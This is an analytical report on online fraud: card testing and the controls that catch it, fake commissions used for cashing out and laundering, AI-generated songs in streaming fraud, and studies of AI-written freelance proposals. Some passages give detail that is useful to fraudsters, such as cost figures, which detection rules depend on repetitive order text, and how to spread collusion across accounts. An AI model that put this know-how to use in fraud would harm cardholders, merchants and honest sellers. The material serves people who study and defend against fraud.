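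Spero's claim that leaving an AI-generated review is illegal under US federal law is too broad. The FTC named AI-generated fakes as one target of its rule on fake reviews, but a review is illegal because the experience it describes is false. A customer who uses a model to word a genuine opinion doesn't break the rule.

In September 2024 the FTC also accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a feature that produced detailed reviews from very little input, including specifics the user had never supplied. According to the complaint, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop selling the feature, and the order became final that December. Two of the five commissioners had opposed the case, partly because the feature also had legitimate uses.

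In December 2025 the FTC, by then led by one of those two commissioners, cancelled the order. It cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and concluded that the complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The rule against fake reviews stayed in force, so a seller who posts a generated fake still risks a penalty, but the company that supplies the writing tool faces less legal risk than it did under the order.

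The United Kingdom puts more responsibility on platforms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. As in the US, the test is whether a review reflects a genuine experience.

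Authorities can also penalise a review site for what it tells the public about its checks. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading customers about how its services worked and for failing to verify that reviews were authentic.

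## Card testing hidden among ordinary-looking orders

Card testing means making payment attempts to learn which stolen or guessed card details still work. The card's bank approves or declines each attempt, just as it does when an ordinary buyer pays. Criminals who hold lists of stolen card numbers want this information because some of the cards have expired and banks have cancelled others, so nobody knows what an untested list is worth. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) uses "enumeration" for automated guessing of card numbers, security codes and expiry dates through online payments. Stripe treats "card testing" and "enumeration" as synonyms.

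Card testing makes the later fraud cheaper. Suppose one stolen card in three works, each marketplace account costs the thief $10, and the marketplace closes an account after its first declined payment. A thief using untested cards needs three accounts, or $30, for every order that goes through, compared with one account, or $10, if the cards have been tested.

### What a test reveals

Even a declined payment can help testers. If the bank declines it for lack of funds, the card is probably genuine. According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, testers prefer to save a card to an account without buying anything, because the bank's check usually doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement. Otherwise they make small payments, which cardholders are less likely to notice and report.

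That helps explain why cheap digital goods, tips and small custom orders attract tests. A $2 crochet pattern needs no delivery address. A tip can be any amount, so $1 looks normal. Small custom orders vary in price and content, so it's hard to define an ordinary one. These are inferences from how testers work, since none of the companies publishes a breakdown by product type.

Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* follows one stolen card in 2025:

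| Date | Event | Recorded Future's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Test | A check soon after the theft |
| 10 October | Test | A check that the card still worked before its sale |
| 21 October | Two tests | A check by a new owner |
| 22 October | Attempted purchase of about $200 from Anthropic, which blocked it | Use of the card |

All four tests took place at one merchant that a ready-made testing service was abusing. The service advertises on Telegram and has English and Chinese interfaces. Four payments in 24 days would probably not trigger a limit on how often a card can be used. The merchant had a better chance of noticing the testing, because a testing service sends it many different cards. Despite the article's title, its analysts couldn't definitively link the card to the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November.

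### What the tests cost a seller

Sellers pay a fee for each payment attempt, and a script can make thousands. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 cards on a $1 item, each attempt costs the seller 5 cents, and 2,000 payments succeed. The seller owes $500 in fees and will probably have to refund the $2,000 it collected. If a tenth of the 2,000 cardholders file chargebacks, and each carries a $15 fee, the seller loses another $3,000. In its account of a wave of attacks in 2022, Stripe warned that card testing can bankrupt small merchants within hours.

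Refunding the suspicious payments early avoids many of those disputes. WooCommerce's *How do I respond to card testing attacks?*, a guide for shops that use its software, asks merchants with more than about 20 unauthorised orders to contact WooCommerce staff, who can refund them in bulk. On a freelance marketplace, though, the seller may have already drawn the $5 portrait by the time the payment is refunded.

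Card testing also harms honest buyers, because banks that see a long run of failed payments at one shop begin to treat all its payments as riskier. Stripe notes that legitimate payments may keep failing after the attack has stopped. If a shop normally receives 1,000 honest $20 orders a day and banks wrongly decline an extra 5% of them, it loses $1,000 of sales a day. Successful tests also look like new customers in the shop's records, so the shop may overestimate its growth.

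The card networks add penalties. Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which Visa (2025) describes in a fact sheet, a merchant can exceed either of two limits in a month:

| Measure | Share | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud reports and disputes, divided by settled payments | 1.5% in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific since April 2026, previously 2.2% | 1,500 |
| Test payments, divided by all authorisation attempts | 20% | 300,000 |

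The second limit counts declined tests as well as approved ones, so a merchant can exceed it even if every test fails. Its minimum is equivalent to about seven attempts a minute for a month, which a script can easily sustain. A shop with fewer than 100,000 settled payments a month reaches the first limit's 1.5% rate before its minimum of 1,500 cases, so small shops mostly escape this programme, though not the other costs.

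*Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a support page from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists the fee as $8 for each dispute or payment reported as fraud. A merchant with 1,500 of these would owe $12,000 for the month. The same fee applies to merchants that exceed the limit on tests. Solidgate, another payment company, warns that merchants may lose their accounts, but describes a 90-day grace period for those that have stayed out of the programme for a year. Mastercard also has a programme for merchants with excessive fraud, and Stripe notes that such programmes can lead to higher processing fees and force merchants to keep money in reserve.

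### Which controls need the orders to look repetitive

Most controls against card testing look at the payment attempts rather than at what the buyer wrote:

| Control | What it looks for | Does it need repetitive order details? |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity limit | Too many attempts from one account, card, device or network address | No |
| Decline-rate alarm | A sudden rise in failed payments | No |
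| Challenge | A script that can't solve a puzzle or behave like a person | No |
| Device and network signals | One machine behind many supposed customers | No |
| Order rule | Nonsense names, or a run of identical cheap orders | Yes |
| Model trained across merchants | Unusual activity by a card, device, buyer or shop | Partly |

A shop might get 1,000 honest payment attempts a day, of which 5% fail. If a tester tries 500 stolen cards there in one day and 70% of them fail, the shop's overall failure rate rises to about 27%. Better names or friendlier messages to the seller would not change that rate. The tester could keep it to 6.3% by trying only 20 cards a day, but would then need 25 days, or 25 such shops, to get through the list.

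Velocity limits have the same weakness. A three-digit security code has only 1,000 possible values, so a limit at one shop offers little protection if the guesser can continue at another. The card network can stop this more easily because it sees attempts on the same card at different shops. Visa's autumn 2025 threat report describes real-time controls on such distributed guessing, and a slower process in which Visa identifies cards that criminals have tested and alerts the banks before anyone uses them to steal money.

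The best-known challenge is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from software. AI models can now solve many of the visual puzzles, but modern CAPTCHAs also use other signs of risk and often show no puzzle. Stripe suggests combining a CAPTCHA with a velocity limit, so that the first payment from a network address doesn't require the test but later ones within several hours do. A stronger challenge is 3-D Secure, in which the card's bank asks the cardholder to confirm the payment, for example in a banking app. 3-D Secure makes it much harder to spend with a stolen card, but testers can still use the bank's response to learn whether the card details are valid.

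Rules that check an order's details are the weakest control. Stripe lists nonsensical customer names and emails as a common symptom of card testing, and WooCommerce shows merchants how to block orders under $5. A lamp shop would lose little by blocking those orders, but a marketplace for digital patterns would turn away many real customers. WooCommerce also warns that testers change tactics during an attack, so merchants have to keep adjusting their rules.

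### Models trained across merchants

A payment processor can compare orders across thousands of shops. In 2025 Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Gautam Kedia, who leads Stripe's applied machine learning, told The Stack that it wasn't obvious language-model methods would work. Like language, payments have patterns and an order in time, but they have fewer distinct elements and less context. Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the introduction to an interview with a Stripe executive, explains that the model evaluates a payment together with recent activity by the same buyer, card, device and merchant.

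The model raised Stripe's detection rate for card testing on large businesses from 59% to 97%, a relative increase of 64%. At those rates, someone testing 1,000 cards would get about 30 past Stripe instead of 410.

The 97% detection rate is probably less reliable for well-disguised tests. Stripe explained in 2022 that card networks didn't tell it which payments were tests, so it had to develop its own method of labelling them. A detection rate is the number of tests caught divided by the number of tests known, and a test disguised well enough to escape both the model and the labelling method would be missing from both numbers. The published result also doesn't include how many legitimate payments the model blocks.

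### What generated content adds

Card testing was already automated before generative AI became widely available. A wave of card testing on Stripe ran from February to August 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. At its peak, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. The number of attempts had grown more than a hundredfold since 2019. In May 2024, Visa (2024) still attributed the scale of these attacks to automated scripts and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A payment attempt consists of numbers and needs no generated content.

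Plausible customer names didn't require AI either, since a hundred first names and a hundred surnames make 10,000 combinations. So nonsense names suggest that many testers haven't bothered with disguise, presumably because they haven't needed it.

AI generation could help card testers more with text that a person reads. Someone who orders a $5 pet portrait normally describes the pet, and a seller who receives 30 identical descriptions will notice. A language model can write a different description for each order, invent a reason for a small tip, or answer a seller's question. It can also fill a new shop with listings, which gives the tester another place to send payments and perhaps to cash out the cards.

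At the lowest price on OpenAI's list, generating 300,000 order messages of 50 words each would cost about $6. If a marketplace requires an account and allows three cards on each, testing 300,000 cards takes 100,000 accounts. Phone codes for those accounts would cost $12,000 at the average price for Amazon codes. Card testers avoid this expense on a marketplace that lets people pay without an account, which is why Stripe recommends requiring a login.

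There is good evidence that criminals use AI to build carding services, but much less evidence that they use it to disguise test orders. Anthropic (2025) reported that a Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code, its programming tool, to maintain an invite-only website that checked and resold stolen cards. The site sent cards to three outside checking services and paced its requests to avoid detection. Anthropic concluded that AI had done work that would typically require a team of skilled developers. Its description of the case mentions no generated customers, messages or orders. The same report has an entry on a service that sold synthetic identities, but that entry repeats the carding entry's list of techniques, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

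Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which a French-speaking hacker with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used Claude while developing a shop for stolen card records. The shop included a map of victims' addresses and used a web address that imitated the French police. This case involves selling card records rather than testing them, though a buyer would have good reason to test the cards. Both cases come from Anthropic, which sells the AI tool involved and wants to show that it polices misuse. But because it has access to the users' conversations, it is better placed than most to report how they used the tool.

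Even if testers generate their order details, the strongest payment checks barely depend on them. Stripe lists names and email addresses among five kinds of information that significantly improve its detection of card testing, but its advanced fraud detection, which examines the device and how the customer uses the site, has the highest impact. Generated text therefore seems most useful against sellers, support staff and small shops with simple rules, and least useful against a large processor.

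### Attack volumes and losses

Almost all published figures on card testing come from companies that sell protection against card fraud. Stripe sells payment processing and a fraud filter called Radar. Visa runs a card network and sells fraud tools, including a score that estimates how likely a payment is to be part of an enumeration attack. In December 2026 it completed its purchase of BioCatch, a fraud-detection company whose products it will add to its own, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Acquires BioCatch to Enhance Fraud Detection* (2026). Since December 2024, Mastercard has owned Recorded Future, which sells data on merchants that card testers abuse.

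| Source | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Estimate from May 2024 | Enumeration causes $1.1 billion of fraud a year |
| Visa | July–December 2025 | Losses from enumeration down 16% on a year earlier |
| Visa | January–June 2026 | Attack volume up 35% on a year earlier, losses down 21.4% |
| Recorded Future | 2024 | 269 million card records posted online |

The 2025 figure comes from Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) and the newest ones from Visa (2026). The 35% rise in volume and the 21.4% fall in losses imply that the loss per unit of attack fell by about 42%. Visa credits its own blocking, which stopped three times as many test payments in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year. *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, concludes that AI makes existing detection methods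 inadequate, but the article's own figures for card testing suggest the opposite.

Better blocking may be only part of the explanation. If banks cancel stolen cards sooner, a tester has to try more of them to find the same number that work. Finding 100 working cards takes about 300 attempts when one in three works and 1,000 when one in ten does, so attempts can rise even as card testing becomes less profitable. This could also explain why two security companies describe 2025 differently. Outpost24's *Carding ecosystem* describes carding as in decline, while Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* says that card testing flourished, helped by industrial-scale support services. Visa thinks that criminals are moving towards scams that persuade cardholders to make the payment themselves.

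Mastercard's best-known claim about detection is less specific. In May 2024 it said that generative AI would double its detection rate for compromised cards, including cards that criminals have stolen but not yet tested. Without a starting rate, that could mean an increase from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

None of these figures measures AI's contribution. Michael Jabbara, who heads Visa's work on payment risk, told American Banker that AI had "dramatically lowered the barrier to entry for fraud". Visa's autumn 2026 report, however, finds that AI creates no entirely new categories of fraud but makes existing attacks faster, larger and more precise. It lists testing payment controls among criminals' uses of AI.

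### When the honest buyer is also a bot

Many of the controls above rely on the assumption that honest buyers are people, so a shop can safely obstruct software. AI shopping agents, which search for products and pay on a customer's behalf, weaken that assumption. In October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double over the following months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

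A shopping agent working for a real customer can look a lot like a card tester. It may fill in a form instantly, never move a mouse, and connect from the same data centre as thousands of other customers' agents. If those agents share a network address, a limit of five cards per address would block the sixth customer. Typing and scrolling patterns also become less useful for detecting fraud when software places the order. If shops loosen these controls for all software, they also make card testing easier.

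The card networks want agents to identify themselves instead. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the shop uses a published key to check which agent sent them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers, also called tokens, that work only for a particular agent within limits the cardholder has approved. A shop can then admit known agents and keep treating other bots as suspect.

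A valid signature shows which software sent an order, but not whether the customer behind it owns the card. Somebody has to check ownership when the customer adds the card to the agent. Card testers already prefer to test cards through this kind of setup, so companies that run shopping agents will probably need their own velocity limits and bank checks.

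## Fake commissions between a fraudster's own accounts

A thief who knows that a stolen card works still has to turn it into money. One way is a fake commission, an order for custom work in which one fraudster, or a group working together, controls both the buyer's and the seller's accounts. For example, the fraudster uses the buyer's account to order a $200 illustration with the stolen card, uploads a file from the seller's account, approves it as the buyer, and withdraws the payout before the cardholder notices the charge.

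The client's review period offers no protection here because the client is part of the fraud. On Upwork, if the client approves the work immediately, only the five-day security hold delays the payout. A cardholder who relies on monthly statements may take weeks to dispute the charge.

If the marketplace keeps a fifth of the $200 price, it pays the seller $160 and earns $40. After the chargeback, it has to return the $200 and pay a dispute fee of perhaps $15. The seller owes it this money but has disappeared, so the marketplace loses $175 overall. If the marketplace can't pay either, the payment processor takes the loss. If the cardholder never notices the charge, the cardholder loses the $200 and the marketplace keeps its $40.

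### Cashing out, laundering and buying reputation

Stolen cards are only one source of money for fake commissions:

| Aim | The buyer's money | Who loses | Who might complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashing out | Stolen cards | Usually the marketplace | The cardholder, often after the payout |
| Laundering | Proceeds of an earlier crime | Nobody on the marketplace | Nobody |
| Buying reputation | The fraudster's own, which comes back minus the marketplace's fee | Honest rivals and later clients | Clients who trusted the ratings |

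Money laundering gives an innocent explanation to money that a criminal already has, often through a false price on an invoice. People often use the term for extracting value from stolen cards too, but Thomson Reuters distinguishes the two. Its example is an Airbnb scheme in which hosts accepted bookings for bogus stays, paid for with stolen cards, and split the money equally with the thieves. Custom work seems well suited to laundering because it has no standard price. A logo can cost $50 or $2,000, and an outsider can't easily tell which is reasonable.

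*Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), from the US State Department, Treasury and FBI, is the clearest official account of fake clients on freelance platforms. It lists as a warning sign a developer who uses a fraudulent client account to raise their own ratings, with the same PayPal account linked to both the developer and client accounts. The North Korean workers also falsified work agreements, invoices and messages from clients, probably to satisfy platforms' checks. The guidance doesn't estimate how often any of this happened.

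Ratings bought this way are cheap. If the marketplace charges a 20% fee, ten $20 orders cost the fraudster $40 and produce ten five-star reviews, each tied to a confirmed purchase. By comparison, a single paid review of a $60 lamp costs an Amazon seller about $35.

### What a finished file used to prove

An order with no deliverable looks like a bare transfer of money, but a detailed portrait that matches the client's description makes an order look like a job that somebody did. An employee investigating a suspicious order could open the file, so a fraudster who wanted the order to pass had to draw something, pay an artist, or reuse an old picture that might be matched to an earlier copy.

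The file also served as evidence in disputes. A finished file in the order record is good evidence against a client's claim that the work never arrived. It is weaker evidence against a cardholder who denies placing the order, because it shows only that somebody delivered something to whoever was using the card. Even so, a fraudulent seller with a plausible file and a friendly message thread could presumably apply for the compensation that Fiverr sometimes pays after an unauthorised charge.

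A fake commission has no real client to judge the work. Only staff at the marketplace or a bank might check it, and they may glance at the file for a minute or never open it. The file can therefore be poor as long as it differs from the other files and roughly fits the request.

At OpenAI's prices, a picture and a 500-word conversation between client and artist cost about 3.2 cents together, so the paperwork for 100 fake commissions costs $3.20. How much that helps depends on the size of the orders:

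| 100 fake commissions at | Payout to the seller | Left after paying artists $20 per picture | Left after generating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 each | $16,000 | $14,000 | About $15,997 |
| $20 each | $1,600 | A loss of $400 | About $1,597 |

These figures don't include the cards and accounts. As with false refund claims, AI makes the most difference to small orders, where making original deliverables used to cost more than the payout. Small orders also attract less attention from cardholders and the marketplace.

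Generated messages weaken another clue. The 2022 guidance tells platforms to look for the same templates in bids and project messages across different accounts, but a language model can write every bid and conversation from scratch.

### Songs and nonsense books

Between January 2008 and June 2009, a British gang put a local musician's songs on iTunes and Amazon through ordinary distributors, then used 24 laptops to buy them with stolen cards, according to CBS News' *Amazon, iTunes scam nets British gang Madonna-like royalties*. The gang made more than 500,000 purchases and collected £500,000 in royalties, Silicon UK's *iTunes, Amazon Fraud Gang Members Jailed* reports. The two shops lost between £750,000 and £1 million. The ringleader was sentenced to four years and eight months.

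The gang's purchases each cost less than £10 and went unnoticed at first, but their total revealed the fraud. A prosecutor quoted in The Independent's *Eleven people sentenced over £1m iTunes and Amazon royalties fraud* said iTunes realised it was paying unknown musicians around Wolverhampton at the rate it would expect to pay Madonna.

The gang didn't need AI because a shop can sell the same song, book, font or crochet pattern half a million times. Each commission normally calls for new work, so generated content makes more difference to fake commissions than to fake sales of digital downloads.

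The author Patrick Reames discovered the best-known case involving books after receiving a tax form from Amazon for almost $24,000 that Reames had never earned. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that someone had used Reames's name and Social Security number to publish *Lower Days Ahead*, computer-generated gibberish sold as a novel for $555, through Amazon's CreateSpace service. Reames found other nonsense books on the site and suspected there were hundreds or thousands. Some that KrebsOnSecurity looked up cost between $220 and $320.

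Authors on CreateSpace typically received 60% of the list price, less production costs, according to Fortune (2018). That is up to $333 a copy, so roughly 72 sales would produce $24,000. The fake identity and the payments are documented, but Reames only suspects that the buyer used stolen cards and that the purpose was money laundering and tax fraud. Nobody has shown publicly who bought the books.

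These figures fit stolen cards better than money laundering. A launderer who bought the book with their own illicit money would lose at least 40% of it to Amazon, while a money mule charges about 10%. Someone using a stolen card would care much less about losing 40%. If every purchase was fraudulent and every cardholder disputed the charge, Amazon would have had to refund about $40,000 and would have lost the $24,000 it had already paid out.

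The gibberish evidently didn't stop the payments, so the fraudster had little reason to write anything better. A model could now write a plausible 200-page guide to commodity trading for about $1.40. The guide would pass a quick look at the sample pages, but $555 would still be an odd price for a paperback by an unknown author.

### Michael Smith's AI-made songs

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI-made songs to hide fake demand. From 2017 to 2024, according to the charges in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he used thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music to play his own songs around the clock and collect royalties.

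In October 2017 Smith emailed himself the sums:

- 52 cloud-computing accounts with 20 bot accounts each made 1,040 bots.
- Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in total.
- At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307.20 a day and $1,207,128 a year.

He needed many songs to spread the streams across. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he later wrote to a partner. His own catalogue was small, so he tried using a music publicist's songs and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he turned to the head of an AI music company, which agreed in February 2019 to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month.

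The daily plays in his 2017 email show why that helped:

| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 661,440 |
| 100 | 6,614 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 100,000 | About 7 |

Smith eventually had hundreds of thousands of songs and boasted in February 2024 of more than 4 billion plays. If he had 400,000 songs, each averaged about 10,000 plays over five years, or five or six a day. A per-song limit on suspicious activity would have to be extremely strict to catch that. Random names for the songs and artists, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball", made the catalogue look like the work of many musicians.

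His bots produced a conspicuous total of 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) puts Taylor Swift's plays on the same kind of YouTube Music subscription that month at 9.3 million. As with the Wolverhampton musicians, somebody who added up everything that reached one payee could have seen how large the total was.

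Some companies did notice. A distributor flagged one of his songs in March 2018 and threatened to remove his releases that October. A streaming platform concluded in 2019 that he was committing fraud. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes songwriters' royalties in the US, stopped paying him, presumably suspicious of how quickly he was producing songs. His representatives offered an explanation for his speed and insisted that a human had written every song.

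Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). The indictment alleged that he took more than $10 million, but he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*).

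### How streaming differs from a marketplace

Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, so Smith's money came out of other musicians' earnings. He paid for the subscriptions himself, mostly from his proceeds, so no cardholder had a reason to object. One bot account playing 636 songs a day at half a cent each brought in about $95 a month, regardless of the subscription price. A marketplace, by contrast, pays a seller only what a buyer has put in, minus a fee. Someone who buys from their own shop therefore loses the fee on each sale, and makes a profit only if the money is stolen or the ratings bring in real clients.

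Fraudsters can still spread the activity across many accounts. A single illustrator who sells $20,000 of portraits in a week will attract much more attention than 50 who sell $400 each. The 50 accounts need 50 believable portfolios and a thousand $20 deliverables, but AI can now supply both.

AI generation couldn't supply Smith's accounts so easily. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the US and abroad to type in the registrations. Between 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million to a company that issued the debit cards he used to pay for the accounts. Software could probably do much of the typing today, but each account would still need a payment method.

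### Thin evidence of generated commissions

There is little public evidence that fraudsters use AI-made deliverables in fake commissions. The 2022 guidance shows that fake clients existed on freelance platforms, but it predates ChatGPT by six months and doesn't mention AI-made work. Smith's case shows that a fraudster found generated content useful for hiding fake demand, but on streaming services. It is reasonable to infer from the two that fraudsters also use AI-made work in fake commissions, but neither source documents a case.

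Card fraud is common in games and other digital goods, but much of it doesn't need a colluding seller. In 2018 Schneier on Security's *Using In-Game Purchases to Launder Money* noted evidence that criminals were buying items in games such as *Clash of Clans* with stolen cards and reselling them to real players for cash.

In 2017, according to Kotaku, a scammer sold pirated games on the game shop itch.io using a payout option that sent buyers' money directly to the seller's PayPal account, so itch.io had no chance to intervene. Itch.io said it would heavily restrict the option.

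How cases come to light may explain part of the gap. A cardholder reports a payment they don't recognise, and the bank records it as card fraud. Neither sees the deliverable or asks who or what made it.

### Signals that don't depend on the file

A convincing portrait doesn't hide that the same person is behind both accounts. O'Reilly defines collusion by the credentials that buyer and seller share, and notes that honest accounts can share them too. A couple may use one laptop, and an illustrator may have a client in the same office. A shared device is therefore a good reason to review an order, but it doesn't justify closing an account automatically.

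Payout details are probably the strongest link between the accounts, because the money has to reach the fraudster somehow. The US guidance recommends a closer look when a client and a developer use the same payment account or similar documents, or when one client gives several developers high ratings within a short time. Organised groups try to avoid such links. Some North Korean workers kept a separate device for each account, and Smith's bots connected through different private networks. Separate bank accounts are more expensive. A mule who takes 10% of a $160 payout costs $16, 500 times the cost of the generated picture and messages.

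Fake clients and sellers also tend to trade only with each other. Imagine 20 clients who place 100 orders on a marketplace with 1,000 similar illustrators. If they chose independently, any particular group of ten illustrators would receive about one of those orders. If all 100 go to the same ten, and those ten have no other clients, the pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A company that keeps hiring the same illustrators could produce part of this pattern, but its illustrators would normally have other clients. The fraudster can disguise the pattern by ordering from other sellers, but those orders use up money or stolen cards and bring in nothing.

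DataVisor's *Buyer-Seller Collusion* describes such a group on a food-delivery platform. More than 50 fake customers, merchants and riders placed over 200 orders to collect the platform's subsidies, but no food was delivered. The customers had similar email addresses, device models and locations, and every "delivery" took between five and ten minutes, which was impossible. DataVisor sells fraud detection, so it chose a case where detection worked. Impossible timing used to be a good clue for custom work too, because a person can't paint a detailed portrait in four minutes. This clue is much weaker now that an honest seller may use AI.

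Links between accounts make early complaints more useful. If each cardholder has a 10% chance of objecting before the payout, a seller who received money from 20 stolen cards has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of facing at least one complaint in time. If the fraudster spreads the same orders over ten seller accounts, the chance for each is only 19% (1 − 0.9²). But if the marketplace has already linked the ten accounts, it can hold the money of all ten after one complaint, and the chance of a timely warning returns to 88%. Holding payouts for longer would raise that chance further. The marketplace could also raise it by applying higher-risk treatment to new sellers who withdraw every payment as soon as it clears, although honest freelancers who need the money quickly do that too.

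This timing doesn't help against laundering, because the buyer never disputes the payment. The marketplace has to look for details shared between accounts, groups of accounts that trade only with each other, and unusual prices. It also earns a fee on every order it doesn't question.

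## Generated proposals and generated work sold to real clients

A genuine client wants the work, looks at it and can refuse to pay. A marketplace lacks this protection when a fraudster controls both sides of an order. But the client usually can't see how the freelancer made the work, and whether that matters depends on what the freelancer promised.

### When using AI is deceptive

Suppose a client pays $200 for a logo and the freelancer generates it with AI in a minute. The client has received what they paid for if the logo fits the brief and the two hadn't agreed on a method. But delivering the same file is deceptive if the listing promised a hand-drawn logo or the client had ruled out AI.

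Cases are harder when nobody mentioned AI, because a client who sees a portfolio of watercolours may reasonably expect a person to paint the next one. A client who wanted exclusive rights to a picture may also be unable to stop others from copying it, because the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts doesn't by itself make someone the author of a generated image.

A generated proposal is less contentious. If it describes the freelancer's real experience, it contains no lie, but it can still make it harder for clients to judge whom to hire.

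### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on proposals comes from Galdin and Silbert, who had access to Freelancer.com's internal records. They studied the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application contained a bid (the price) and a short written proposal.

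To measure how well a proposal suited the job, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about it, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The final score was

s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

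which ranges from 0 to 18. A proposal received no tailoring points if it was more than 96% identical to another by the same freelancer. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time to read the job post and apply | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
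| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |

Before ChatGPT, a freelancer with the better proposal could ask for about $126 and be as likely to get the job as an otherwise identical rival asking for $100. Clients had good reason to care about proposals, since freelancers whose proposals scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Most applicants spent less than two minutes on a proposal, but that was apparently enough to separate people who had read the job post from people who hadn't.

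In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, more than double the old average, and those that took longer to submit tended to score lower. Freelancers who spent more time on an application were still more likely to earn five stars if hired, but clients could no longer see that effort in the proposal.

The later figure for five-star results is based on only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before ChatGPT, so a small effect may remain. Clients still gave tailored proposals some weight, worth $14.85, even though the proposals no longer predicted good work.

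### The simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert used pre-ChatGPT data to estimate each freelancer's ability, the lowest pay they would accept for the job, and how much clients would pay for ability. They then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information and clients can consider only the price and visible facts such as ratings and country.

In this simulated market, clients hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This happened mainly because visible facts explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so clients had little else to judge it by, and because able freelancers tended to need higher pay, which hurt them when everyone had to compete on price. Freelancers in the top fifth for both ability and required pay had the largest drop in their chance of being hired, at 24%.

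Skilled freelancers bear most of the harm. Average pay falls by 5% and freelancers as a group end up 4% worse off, while clients gain slightly because lower prices more than make up for poorer hires.

These figures probably overstate what has happened so far. The simulation removes the signal completely, while the real signal lost less than half of its value to clients. Its clients also can't interview or test anyone, and it assumes that AI doesn't change how well freelancers code. The records show a similar fall in average winning bids, from $113 to $108, but that could have other causes. The lowest bidder won 16% of awarded jobs, down from 24%, but the average number of applicants per job had more than doubled, from 29 to 63, so this doesn't show that clients cared less about price.

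### From proposals to reviews and prices

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023 to study the same AI writing tool. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the proposal and the job post. After the tool's launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79%. The tool had written only about 17% of the proposals, but clients couldn't tell which ones, so freelancers who wrote their own presumably lost some credibility too.

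Using the tool seemed to raise a freelancer's chance of a reply from about 7% to 10.6%, though the estimate was only weakly significant. The benefit faded after two months, perhaps because clients learned to discount tailored proposals. The correlation between replies and freelancers' review scores rose by 5%. A shift towards reviews favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have none. The researchers found no change in how many jobs led to a hire or in how many the freelancers completed.

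Ordinary job applications show a similar pattern. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

Over a longer period, clients may also be giving less weight to evidence that is harder to fake. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used self-description, credentials, reputation and price to predict how many contracts a freelancer would get, and estimated how much each contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the categories most exposed to AI,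 such as translation, relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the data, the changes were 10.1% and 1.8%.

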